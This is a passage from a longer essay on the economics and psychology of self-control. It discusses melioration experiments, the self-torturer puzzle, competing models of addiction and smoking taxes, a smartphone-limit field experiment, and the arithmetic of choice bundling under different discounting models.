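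This can happen without hyperbolic discounting, or any discounting at all. A perfectly patient person will choose A every time if they compare only the current payoffs. Their preference doesn't reverse as the choice comes near. On Monday they would choose A for Friday, because on Friday A will still be better by 2. In the drink example, by contrast, someone asked a few days ahead would choose the clear morning.

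Discounting can also lead to the same choices, because a person who knows about the later loss of 5 but gives it less than 40% of its full weight will prefer A. Herrnstein and colleagues therefore describe people by the weight they give to the indirect effects of a choice, from 0 for a pure meliorator to 1 for someone who gets the most out of the series. They say the weight may be low because the person does not notice or understand these effects, or because the person understands them but cannot resist the better immediate payoff.

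They ran experiments to find out when each of these happens. In an earlier study, from 1986, seventeen people pressed one of two keys and earned two cents per press, with a forced wait between presses. The wait was always two seconds shorter after one key than after the other, but both waits grew longer as the quicker key's share of the last ten choices rose. After 100 practice choices, participants had ten minutes to earn as much as they could.

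The best strategy was to press the slower key throughout. Pressing only the quicker one earned 67% as much. None of the 17 found the best strategy. Sixteen pressed the quicker key more often than the slower one, and over 40% of them pressed the quicker key at least nine times out of ten.

The 1993 experiments repeated this design with several changes, and the results depended heavily on how the payoffs appeared. People chose the better immediate option about 78% of the time when it saved waiting time, but only 31% of the time when it paid a fraction of a cent more and the amount was shown on the screen. Numbers on a screen are easier to compare with earlier ones than waits are, so participants who saw the amounts probably found it easier to notice that both payoffs were falling.

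People also did better when the payoffs depended on fewer of their past choices. In a later experiment with waiting times, people earning coins chose the quicker option about 85% of the time when the waits depended on their last ten choices, and 46% when they depended on the last three. Even ten choices covered only about fifty seconds. Few people discount the next minute by 60%, so ordinary discounting can't explain much of the preference for the quicker option.

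Impatience might still have had a more direct effect if people disliked waiting for a coin to drop. To test this, the experimenters ran the same task with coins that participants lost instead of gained, so a quick coin was no longer tempting. People did slightly better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The most useful experiment gave three groups of 12 people different instructions. The group given no hint chose the quicker option 86% of the time in the last third of the session. The group given a hint that repeated choices might change the speed of both options chose it 73% of the time. The third group was told which option sped up both payoffs and which slowed them down, but still chose the one that slowed them down 40% of the time. Only three people in that group came close to the best strategy.

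The people given no hint may not have made a reasoning error. They had no particular reason to suspect that earlier choices mattered, and picking the faster option was sensible given what they could see. It is harder to say the same of those given the strong hint. Some told the experimenters afterwards that they had not fully believed it, because each choice seemed to contradict it. Others could state a reasonable rule at the end of the session but had not been following it. The four experimenters disagreed about whether these results pointed to a failure of understanding or of motivation, and with 12 people in each group, the data could hardly settle the question.

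### Steps too small to matter

Quinn's self-torturer has neither of these problems, because he does not expect to stop next week and he knows exactly what his choices add up to. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, first published in 1990, he can spend part of each week trying any setting before the dial returns to where it was, so he can feel how bad 900 is while he is still at 50. But 51 feels the same as 50 and brings another $10,000, so he seems to have what Quinn calls a "clear and repeatable reason" to go up. Quinn saw the same pattern in puffs of smoke and lung cancer, and in pleasant moments of idleness and wasted lives, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013).

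Quinn advised picking an acceptable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. This is obviously better than ending in agony, but it is hard to justify. Suppose the man decides to stop at 100. When he gets there, he would rather stop at 101, and he still can. If being rational only means serving his preferences, it is hard to see why he should turn down something he prefers.

Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice, answers that people judge a situation by itself, as good, acceptable or terrible, as well as comparing pairs of options. The man may prefer each setting to the one before it and still recognise that he is moving from an acceptable life to a terrible one. On this view he has good reason to stop while his situation is still acceptable, even though he would prefer the next setting.

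Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, also want to keep the man's preferences as they are. They start from the fact that many projects have no definite point at which they succeed or fail. Nobody can say which hour of work makes a manuscript a book, or which turn of the dial ends a life free from serious pain. A person with such a project must do enough for it overall, and may act for its sake at particular moments even when something else would be preferable for that moment alone. The self-torturer may therefore refuse the next $10,000 at any of many settings. He goes wrong if he never refuses, but no single step need have been the mistake.

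Other philosophers think some of the steps must be mistakes. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss an argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which the man tries the settings many times in random order and describes the pain each time. Setting 0 and the top setting feel very different, so his descriptions must change somewhere between them. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, which is evidence that the second hurts slightly more. At some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

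Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not how he would describe the same setting on another occasion. They also offer a case without hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure, so a smoker faces an identical choice every time. There is no tipping point, yet the smoker may want every next cigarette and not want the disease that a lifetime of smoking would probably bring.

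The smoker's case is less damaging to the standard theory than it looks. The chance of getting cancer from a lifetime's cigarettes can't be greater than the sum of the chances from each one. So if the lifetime risk outweighs all the pleasure of smoking, the risk from a single cigarette outweighs the pleasure of that cigarette, as long as the pleasures and harms can be added up. A smoker who asks what difference one cigarette could make is treating a small risk as no risk. This reasoning rules out even the first cigarette, so someone who thinks an occasional cigarette is reasonable will want to reject one of the assumptions.

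Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, explains why the mistaken step is so hard to find by comparing the puzzle to the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, five grains would be a heap. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a sharp boundary that nobody can know or the boundary is simply not settled, but they widely agree that removing one grain does not always leave a heap.

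One of Elson's examples is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. If a cairn needs exactly 15 stones and each takes half an hour, a shepherd with ten hours of daylight can watch television for two and a half hours and then must start. Without an exact number, one stone fewer never seems to matter, so there never seems to be a reason to start now. But if he keeps putting it off, one of those half-hours will leave him with too little time to build a cairn, even if nobody can say which one.

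For the self-torturer, Elson gives each payment a value of 5 and lets the disvalue of the pain grow by about a third with every setting. With these numbers, the tenth step is the last one worth taking, and from the sixteenth setting on the man would rather be back at 0. The real trade-off is vaguer, so he can't tell which step is the last good one, but some steps further up are clearly bad.

Whether this describes Quinn's man depends on what he cares about. If he cares only about differences he can feel between neighbouring settings, his preferences are circular, and no set of numbers can represent them. But in most everyday cases the steps have effects that add up whether or not anyone notices them. At 5% a year, skipping a £100 contribution leaves a pension about £430 smaller after thirty years. That loss is small, but the saver can measure it and compare it with whatever they bought instead.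 Elson's account therefore fits the saver better than a circular preference does. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account is more useful to someone deciding when to stop, because on their account that person can refuse a step without first proving that it is the bad one.

### Telling them apart

Warning people about what they will do should help a naive postponer most. If the person in the four-week example learns in week 2 that they will wait again in week 3, they act at a cost of 5 instead of 13. The same warning doesn't help a meliorator, who already expects to choose A next time, or the self-torturer, who knows that he will want the next $10,000. A meliorator needs to hear how today's choice affects later payoffs, and the experiment with hints suggests that even a plain statement of this will convince only some people. A warning about future weakness can also persuade someone to give in now,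 as the coupon example shows.

Showing people the running total does not reliably change their choices. In one of the 1993 experiments, half of the 64 participants saw an arrow that tracked the share of their recent choices going to each option. It made no significant difference in the second half of the paid session. The experimenters had not explained what the arrow meant, so a labelled display might do better. A postponer who sees a list of earlier delays might make a more accurate forecast, although O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people who know they are usually too optimistic about projects can still be too optimistic about the current one. The self-torturer has always had the total available. Trying out setting 900 can persuade him that he must stop somewhere, but he still can't work out from it where to stop.

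A third test is to offer the whole series as one choice. Someone choosing between always A, at 2 each time, and always B, at 5 each time, can pick B without knowing about internalities. For the postponer, the date of the offer matters. If they can bind themselves before the first week, when all four costs are still in the future, they choose week 1, at a cost of 3. If the offer comes in week 1, they choose week 2, at a cost of 5, because they discount that cost to 2.5, which looks better than 3. An offer made in week 1 therefore removes the mistaken forecast but not the present bias.

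The same test can separate the two readings of the self-torturer. Suppose he may choose any of the 1,001 settings at the start and keep it for good. If he picks 10 and would not swap it for 11, he has a consistent ranking, and going past 10 would have been a mistake. If he would keep swapping his choice for the next setting up until he would rather go back to 0, his preferences are circular, and he can't settle on a setting even with all of them available. He would then need fewer options, or a rule for stopping that doesn't depend on comparing neighbouring settings.

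The retirement saver could be in any of these positions. Someone who is sure they will start next month should look at what they did in the last twelve months. Someone who has never worked out what a contribution grows into may only need to see the £430. A saver who knows all this and still thinks one month can't matter would do better to make one decision for all thirty years. One person can have several of these problems, so a saver whose forecasts become perfectly accurate may still skip this month's payment because it is only £100.

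## Addiction as a series of preferred choices

In the drink example, drinking tonight didn't change how much the person wanted a drink tomorrow. Cigarettes, alcohol and opiates do change later wants, so smoking today affects both how good a smoker's later days will be and what they will choose on those days. Economists have modeled this process in several ways, and they disagree about whether the smoker makes a mistake and whether the smoker would reject the total.

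### How one cigarette leads to another

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, built the standard economic model of addiction from two effects, which smoking illustrates. The first is a form of tolerance. Past smoking lowers a person's well-being, so a long-term smoker enjoys the same number of cigarettes less than a newcomer does. The second is reinforcement. Past smoking raises the value of one more cigarette, because going without has become worse, so smoking more now leads to smoking more later.

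A simplified version needs only four numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a person decides each month whether to smoke, and is hooked if they smoked the month before.

| | Does not smoke this month | Smokes this month |
|---|---|---|
| Not hooked | 10 | 14 |
| Hooked | 0 | 9 |

Being hooked makes both options worse, but it increases the gain from smoking from 4 to 9. Someone who never smokes gets 10 every month. Someone who always smokes gets 14 in the first month and 9 in every later month. A hooked smoker who quits gets 0 for one month and then 10 every month. Putting off quitting by a month therefore brings 9 more this month and 10 less next month.

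Becker and Murphy let smoking vary continuously. Past smoking forms a stock, which grows with each cigarette and fades with time. Smoking more today leads to smoking more later if

(r + 2d) × a > b

Here r is the rate at which the person discounts the future, d is the rate at which the stock fades, a is how much a larger stock raises the value of one more cigarette, and b is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock increases as the stock grows. A larger stock makes the next cigarette both more attractive and more harmful, and the added attraction has to outweigh the added harm. Impatience makes this more likely because much of the harm comes later.

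If reinforcement is strong enough, there is a tipping point below which smoking dwindles to nothing and above which it climbs to a high level. Becker and Murphy think this is why many people use no cigarettes or cocaine, many use a lot, and few use a little. A temporary push past the tipping point, such as peer pressure in adolescence, can have a permanent effect. Smith and Tasnádi also found support for this kind of reinforcement when they reviewed research on how opiates act in the mammalian brain (*A Theory of Natural Addiction*, 2005).

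### Four accounts of one smoker

Becker and Murphy's smoker knows all these numbers and discounts exponentially, by a factor of δ a month. A hooked smoker compares 9 now with 10 next month, which is worth 10 × δ today, and keeps smoking if δ is below 0.9. To start, a person has to be more impatient, with δ below 0.8. Someone with a δ of 0.85 wouldn't start smoking, but wouldn't quit if already hooked.

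Suppose that a divorce makes a month without cigarettes worth 8 to the non-smoker instead of 10, while smoking is still worth 14. The person with a δ of 0.85 starts to smoke and carries on after the bad month ends. This person is extremely impatient, since a payoff a year away counts for only about a seventh of its value. Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality allows such impatience. It also allows a perfectly patient addict, if steady smoking is worth more than 10.

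In "A Theory of Rational Addiction," Becker and Murphy argue that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still if someone stopped them from using. In their model, a smoker who became addicted after a divorce may wish the divorce had never happened. But given the divorce, the smoker would have chosen the same series of cigarettes in advance, and so does not reject their combined result.

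Gruber and Kőszegi's *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) keeps the stock of past smoking in the model but makes the smoker present-biased. With β at 0.89, the Berkeley average for work, and no other discounting, next month's loss of 10 counts as 8.9, slightly less than the gain of 9 from smoking now. As with the chore that took 10% more effort each week, a naive smoker can put off quitting for years, while a sophisticated one quits soon. Beforehand, either would have chosen to quit on the first possible date.

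However, a bias this mild would not make anyone start smoking, so the first cigarettes must have another explanation. A non-smoker gains 4 from the first month of smoking, then either loses 10 the month after by quitting or loses 1 in every later month by continuing.

Herrnstein and Prelec's *A Theory of Addiction* (1992) applies melioration to drugs and alcohol. In its example, a smoker compares only the current payoffs of smoking and not smoking. Smoking is better by 14 to 10 at the start and by 9 to 0 once the person is hooked. Life gets worse along the way, but the smoker does not trace the decline to smoking, because each cigarette helps at the time. With a real drug, the decline is slower and easier to blame on something else. This smoker can be perfectly patient, and would choose a lifetime of 10s without smoking over a lifetime of 9s with it if shown the two side by side.

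The fourth account comes from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). Most of the time, their smoker is in a "cold" mode and weighs all the consequences correctly. But a cue, such as the smell of smoke in a bar, can trigger a "hot" mode in which the person smokes regardless of their preferences. Past use makes cues more likely to trigger the hot mode. In the cold mode, the smoker knows this can happen and may avoid bars or enter treatment.

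Suppose that cues trigger smoking in a share p of all months, and that the smoker is perfectly patient. Quitting in a month without a cue lowers that month's payoff by 9. Having quit raises the next month's payoff by 10 if there is no cue, but by only 5 if there is one, because the person smokes anyway and gets 14 instead of 9. Quitting is therefore worthwhile only if 10 − 5p is greater than 9, so p must be below one in five. A smoker who faces more cues than that may sensibly stop trying to quit. They would still reject the overall outcome if they could have a life without cues. But they did not prefer the cue-triggered cigarettes even while smoking them, so the series does not meet the first condition of the one-person version of Kahn's problem.

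The predictions differ as follows.

| Model | Price rises | Quit attempts | Demand for restrictions | Rejects the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Smokes less, and starts to cut down when a rise is announced | Quits abruptly once it is worthwhile; may fail while looking for a method | None | No |
| Present-biased addiction | Much the same | Naive smokers plan to quit and postpone it | Only from smokers who foresee their own reversals | Yes, if asked in advance |
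| Melioration | Responds to the current price only | Few until the smoker notices the decline | None until then | Yes, on seeing both totals |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Deliberate smoking falls; cue-triggered smoking does not | Sincere attempts that cues defeat | Strong, especially for avoiding cues | Yes, but not all of it was preferred |

### What smokers do

In early tests of these models, economists examined whether people smoke less when the price is going to rise. One of them, *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), used a national health survey and found that smokers were not myopic. Later tests linked smoking to the next year's prices. Gruber and Kőszegi point out that smokers could rarely have known those prices. States raised cigarette taxes 160 times between 1973 and 1996, and legislatures had passed only 8 of those increases at least a year in advance.

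They looked instead at the months between when a tax was passed and when it took effect, using birth records that included how much each mother smoked. Mothers smoked less in those months, although cigarette sales rose, presumably because people were stocking up. This is evidence against the idea that smokers consider only current payoffs. It doesn't distinguish rational addiction from the present-biased version, because the two predict nearly the same response and the estimate was too imprecise. Women who are pregnant or have just given birth may also think further ahead than most smokers.

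Becker and Murphy explain failed attempts to quit as a search for a less painful way to stop. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say the same about getting married. Gruber and Kőszegi cite figures from the early 1990s showing that the average American smoker tried to quit every eight and a half months, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. These smokers could be experimenting with different methods, but it is hard to believe that they learn so slowly.

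Young smokers also predict their own behaviour badly. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, as were 72% of those who expected to continue.

Time-consistent and time-inconsistent smokers differ most sharply in their demand for restrictions. A nicotine patch makes not smoking less unpleasant, so any smoker might want one. A bet with a friend makes smoking less attractive, which is of no use to a time-consistent person because it only penalizes an option they would not choose anyway. Yet smokers make such bets, and tell people about their plans so that failure will be embarrassing. In one experiment, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit, but the experimenters set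 up that scheme, so it is weaker evidence of demand than the bets are.

The cigarette tax that a government should charge depends heavily on the choice of model. Under rational addiction, the tax should cover only the harm that smokers do to other people. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated the harm that smokers do to themselves, based on an average loss of six years of life, at $30.45 a pack, about a hundred times the usual estimates of the harm to others. A present-biased smoker takes most of this harm into account, but with β at 0.9 ignores a tenth of it, or about $3 a pack.

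The best tax is somewhat lower than $3 because a sophisticated smoker already holds back a little to influence what they will do later. The calculation gives between $0.33 and $2.89, depending on how quickly the stock fades and how strongly it drives smoking. The economists ruled out the lowest figures because of how quickly smokers had adjusted to past tax rises, and settled on at least $1 a pack. The average tax was then 65 cents. Their estimate leaves out non-fatal illness and assumes that the smoker's long-run preferences are the ones that count. They think the tax should be higher for naive smokers. In a 2004 paper, Gruber and Kőszegi add that the usual analysis of who bears a tax no longer holds, because the tax also affects the smoker's self-control.

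### Do steep discounters become users, or users steep discounters?

People who use addictive substances tend to discount the future more steeply than people who don't. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019) describe the association as medium-sized in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, citing a 2011 meta-analysis by James MacKillop and colleagues. Later meta-analyses also linked steep discounting to obesity and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, so it isn't specific to drug use.

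This evidence fits present bias and Becker and Murphy's model equally well, because impatient people are also more likely to become addicted in their model. The usual tasks measure how steeply someone discounts, but seldom whether their preferences reverse. They also mostly use hypothetical money, so some of the difference between groups could come from how well people handle the arithmetic.

Some evidence suggests that steep discounting precedes addiction. Scholten and colleagues describe a study by Audrain-McGovern and colleagues that followed young people from age 15 to 21. Steeper discounting at the start predicted 11% higher odds of taking up smoking. That effect is modest, and a teenager's discounting could reflect family circumstances that also encourage smoking.

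Other studies suggest that discounting changes with use. In one, 80 smokers had cognitive behavioural therapy. At the end of treatment, discounting had not changed in quitters or non-quitters. A year later, it had fallen only among those who were not smoking. In another study, of 56 smokers, discounting of both money and cigarettes fell in a group rewarded for not smoking, but not in a group that smoked as normal. In a similar study of 28 smokers, discounting fell when the choices involved both money and cigarettes, but not when they involved money alone.

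These studies are small, and the people who stayed off cigarettes for a year may have differed from the rest in other ways. Causation may well run in both directions. If smoking makes people less patient, that is another way it reinforces itself, because addicted smokers then give even less weight to the better months after quitting.

### The smartphone experiment

Researchers can study addiction experimentally by paying people to use their phones less, whereas getting people addicted to cigarettes would be unethical. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested separately for the two parts of their definition of addiction: habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

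About 2,000 American adults with Android phones joined the experiment in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. It ran for twelve weeks, with surveys every three weeks, and the app kept recording for a few weeks after the last survey.

A randomly chosen quarter of the participants received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests that use is habit-forming, because otherwise it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

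The economists had announced the bonus three weeks before it began. People who took their own habits into account would have started cutting down immediately, since a weaker habit would make the later reduction easier. The participants' response was at most modest, about 12% of what the model predicts for someone with full foresight. Yet they correctly predicted that the bonus would keep affecting their use after it ended. They knew about the habit but largely ignored it when choosing, much as some of Herrnstein's participants ignored a rule they could state. The mothers who smoked less before a tax rise show that smokers have some foresight, but their response could still be much smaller than full foresight would produce.

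In the other treatment, 60% of participants, chosen independently of the bonus, could set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed, and most people could reopen it only after a delay or not at all. Participants were neither required nor paid to set limits, but 78% set limits tight enough to matter and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over the twelve weeks.

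On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits on their app use for three weeks, which Becker and Murphy's addict would have no reason to do. But they did not fully foresee their self-control problems. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded people of their recent use.

Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, so the direct effect of these problems is the 22 minutes. This is a cautious estimate, because a limit probably removes only some of the problems. Each extra minute today also strengthens the habit, which increases use on later days. When the model includes this, self-control problems account for a total of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. That figure is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how demand responds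 to price and how quickly habits fade.

Participants vary widely around the average. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the first survey, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The typical participant would reject perhaps a third of their total use, which is a milder complaint than that of a smoker who wishes they had never started.

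Using the apps less also helped only modestly. The bonus improved a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. The limits had a smaller effect on the same index, and it was not statistically significant.

The participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and short videos have since become much more common. Adjusting the sample to resemble the national population made the estimated self-control problems larger. But the surveys had guided people through setting their limits, and the economists expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

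### Disease, habit or choice

Many doctors and neuroscientists would say that all these models are wrong to treat addiction as a series of preferred choices. In their view, addiction is a brain disease, and an addict who keeps using while losing a job and a family no more prefers to use than someone with a tremor chooses to shake.

The usual reply to the view that addiction is a disease is that drug use responds to consequences in a way that the symptoms of most diseases, such as tremors, do not. Drug use has causes in the brain, but so does all behaviour. Becker and Murphy cite evidence that small increases in liquor taxes considerably reduce deaths from cirrhosis, which mostly affects heavy drinkers. They also note that most of the soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam stopped after returning to the United States.

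This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that cirrhosis deaths could have fallen because fewer people became heavy drinkers, not because heavy drinkers cut down. Some of the veterans did not stop, and others switched from drugs to alcohol. Incentives can also lose their effect. Scholten and colleagues describe a trial of 116 smokers in which adding rewards for abstinence to therapy increased the number who had quit by the end of treatment, but the advantage had disappeared at follow-up. Addicts respond to incentives, but that doesn't mean that stopping is easy or that they could stop by deciding to.

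The objection from habit is harder to answer, because an action that a cue sets off automatically isn't a preferred choice, however often the person repeats it. More than 70% of the participants in the phone experiment often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, and many of them probably did so without weighing anything up first. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, the action itself isn't a choice, but the person makes one earlier, when they can still decide whether to leave the phone in another room. The limits in the experiment also moved the choice earlier, since people set them a day ahead.

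Medical treatment can still help a lot if addiction is partly a series of choices. Suppose a treatment raises the value of an addicted smoker's first month without cigarettes from 0 to 2. Putting off quitting then brings 7 more this month and 8 less next month. The smoker with a β of 0.89 counts that later loss as 7.12, which is more than the gain of 7, so they quit today.

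## How bundling changes the balance, and whether people do it

Choice bundling means deciding about several payoffs at once. It leaves the payoffs themselves unchanged, unlike a treatment that makes the first month without cigarettes easier. In the drink example, the person takes the drink tonight because a clear morning worth 8 counts for only 4 when it is a day away. If they had to pick the same option for several evenings together, they would also weigh the later evenings, for which the clear morning counts for more than the drink.

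### Adding up the evenings

The standard model discounts each reward in a bundle by its own delay and adds up the results. For a hyperbolic discounter,

value of a bundle = A / (1 + k × D₁) + A / (1 + k × D₂) + … + A / (1 + k × Dₙ)

Here A is what each reward is worth on arrival, and D₁ to Dₙ are the delays until each of the n rewards. With k at 1 per day, as before, the next five evenings look like this to someone choosing tonight:

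| Evening | Drink | Clear morning | Morning's advantage | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 5.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Second | 2.50 | 2.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| Third | 1.67 | 2.00 | +0.33 | −0.50 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 1.60 | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 1.33 | +0.33 | +0.18 |

Tonight the drink is worth 1 more than the morning, but on every later evening the morning is worth more, because an extra day's wait matters less when both rewards are some way off. If the person chooses for four evenings at once, including tonight, the drinks are still worth slightly more in total. Over five evenings, the drinks are worth 11.42 and the mornings 11.60, so the person chooses the mornings. Their k and the value of each drink and morning haven't changed.

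If one choice covered all hundred evenings, the mornings would be worth 33.6 and the drinks 25.9, so the person would reject the hundred drinks even with the first one in front of them. This partly answers the worry about when to offer someone the total, since here the offer doesn't have to come early.

Bundling works less well for temptations that come up less often, because the later choices are further away and each adds less to the total. Someone who drinks only on Fridays, with the same k and payoffs, needs a bundle of twelve Fridays, or nearly three months.

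The margin between the two rewards matters even more. In principle, a hyperbolic discounter will always prefer the larger reward if the series is long enough, because the later advantages shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit. But the daily drinker would have to bundle 220 evenings if the clear morning is worth 6 instead of 8, and about 33,600 evenings, or 92 years, if it is worth 5.5.

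### Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounters

Bundling identical pairs can't change an exponential discounter's choice. Suppose each pair offers a smaller reward A, or a larger reward B that comes L days later. If the smaller reward in one pair is D days away, the advantage of the larger one is

B × δ^(D + L) − A × δ^D = δ^D × (B × δ^L − A)

The part in brackets is the same for every pair, and δ^D is always positive. So if the larger reward has the lower discounted value in one pair, it does in all of them, and adding the pairs together widens the gap. With δ at 0.5 per day, five drinks are worth 9.69 tonight and five clear mornings are worth 7.75. The drinks are worth 1.25 times as much as the mornings, the same ratio as for one drink and one morning.

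The proof assumes that the pairs are identical and that their values add up, so that a fifth drink in a row is as good as the first. If both assumptions hold, anyone who switches to the larger reward when the choices are bundled does not discount exponentially.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounters can switch, and usually sooner than hyperbolic ones. Take the simplest case, with δ at 1, so that β reduces all later rewards equally. In a bundle of n pairs, only the first of the smaller rewards is immediate, so

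n smaller rewards = A + (n − 1) × β × A
n larger rewards = n × β × B

The larger rewards win if

n > A × (1 − β) / (β × (B − A))

For the drink and the morning, with β at 0.5, this means n must be more than 1.67, so bundling two evenings is enough. The two drinks are together worth 7.5 and the two mornings 8. Two Fridays would also be enough, because with δ at 1 a reward a week away counts as much as one tomorrow.

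With β at 0.89, the Berkeley average for work, a person gives in only if the morning is worth less than about 5.6. If it is worth 5.5, bundling two choices is enough to make them hold out. If it is worth 5.1, they need to bundle seven.

When δ is below 1, a bundle may never be long enough to make someone choose the clear mornings. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.7 per day, the clear morning is worth 2.2 less than the drink tonight. Valued from tonight, it is worth 0.21 more on the second evening, 0.15 more on the third, and less each time after that, so the gains never total more than 0.7. This person would choose the clear morning every time if asked a day ahead, but would choose a lifetime of drinks if the series had to start tonight. Bundling can still help them if the series starts tomorrow.

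### The option that a bundle removes

The hyperbolic drinker would also prefer to start abstaining tomorrow. Tonight they value five drinks at 11.42 and five clear mornings at 11.60, but they value a drink tonight followed by four clear mornings at 12.60. They therefore choose the bundle of five clear mornings only if they can't choose to drink tonight and abstain afterwards.

An imposed bundle rules out drinking tonight and being sensible from tomorrow, because one choice fixes the whole series. In a suggested bundle, the person still chooses each time, but someone tells them that today's choice predicts the later ones. This can change what they do only if they come to believe that drinking tonight makes later clear mornings less likely. Otherwise, they can still have the drink and plan to be sensible from tomorrow.

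Thinking about later choices could therefore make self-control worse, and some consumer psychologists have proposed that it does. They suggest that a person who sees today's treat as the first of many similar decisions finds it easier to accept because they expect to choose something healthier next time. Thinking about the series can strengthen or weaken self-control, depending on whether the person sees later choices as tied to this one or as a chance to make up for it.

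### When one choice fixes the series

The additive formula applies most directly to imposed bundles, and one early test of it used rats. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats two levers. One immediately delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar solution, depending on the session. The other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each cycle lasted six seconds whichever lever the rat pressed, so choosing the immediate reward didn't bring the next chance sooner.

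In the bundled sessions, one lever press produced the chosen reward three times in a row, each time with its own delay, before the levers came back. The experiment ran for 72 sessions, with single rewards in the first and last quarters and bundles in between. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when rewards were bundled. The difference was clearest when the immediate amount was between 50 and 100 microlitres, where neither lever was much more attractive than the other. It was statistically significant in both halves of the experiment, though less strongly in the second.

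Once a rat has pressed a lever, it can't change its choice before the second delivery, and nobody thinks it has made a resolution. The experiment shows that later rewards can affect a present choice by adding to its value, even without planning or self-criticism.

A later experiment with rats supports this only in part. Stein, Smits and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of reward bundling on male rats' preference for larger–later food rewards*, gave separate groups of rats bundles of one, three or nine food rewards. Rats with bundles of nine chose the larger, later food more often than the other groups did, but rats with bundles of three did not differ significantly from rats with single rewards.

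When the experimenters went back to single rewards, the rats that had received bundles of nine still chose the larger, later food more often than they had before the experiment. Adding up several rewards can't explain this, because each choice now brought only one. These rats may have got used to waiting, like the two pigeons that kept choosing the larger reward after Ainslie and Herrnstein shortened the delay again. If so, practice could explain some of the apparent effect of bundling.

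Bundling money creates another problem in studies of people, because three payments of $1,000 are more money than one, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A bundle could therefore make someone look more patient only because more is at stake. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, avoided this by dividing the same total into instalments. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later. The bundled questions split each option into three or nine equal payments. One offered a choice between three payments of about $167, made now, in three weeks and in six weeks, and three payments of about $333, made in three, six and nine weeks.

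The researchers lengthened or shortened the delay after each answer until the two options were about equally attractive. For single payments, the typical participant would wait up to about 266 days for the larger sum. The wait rose to 443 days for each payment when there were three payments, and to 715 days when there were nine.

For a person who would wait 266 days for a single payment, the additive formula predicts a wait of about 407 days for a bundle of three and 653 for a bundle of nine, which is close to the observed figures. But the formula is much less accurate for individuals. The gaps between participants' predicted and actual delays had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about seven for bundles of three and nine for bundles of nine. Stein and Madden could show neither that the formula was wrong on average nor that it matched the data within a negligible margin.

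Calculation errors of the kind that Enke and colleagues found are another possible explanation. Nine payments on nine dates are harder to value than one, so some participants may have noticed only that one option paid twice as much in total. They would then have accepted long waits without discounting each payment and adding up the results. A version of the task that shrank the payments instead of delaying them would help separate the two explanations.

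The questions were also hypothetical. Nobody had to wait 715 days, and participants received $1.50 whatever they chose, for a survey that typically took about six minutes. People may answer such questions honestly but misjudge how they would feel if $500 were actually on offer.

Most bad habits involve later losses as well as forgone gains. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, therefore asked half of a group of 302 smokers about receiving money and the other half about losing it. For losses, the patient choice is to accept a smaller loss now to avoid a larger one later. In their example, k is 0.003 per day. A loss of $900 in a year counts as about $430 today, so a person would rather face it than lose $450 now. But if the person must choose between losing $900 at the end of each of the next three years and losing $450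 at the start of each, the later losses count as $307 on average and the sooner ones as $269, so the person would rather take the smaller losses, starting now.

The smokers gave more weight to delayed gains and delayed losses when these came in bundles, and the increase was larger for losses. Bundles of nine had no more effect than bundles of three, possibly because the task was too coarse to detect a difference. The task also put some later payments beyond the life expectancy of 57 participants, but excluding them did not change the main results.

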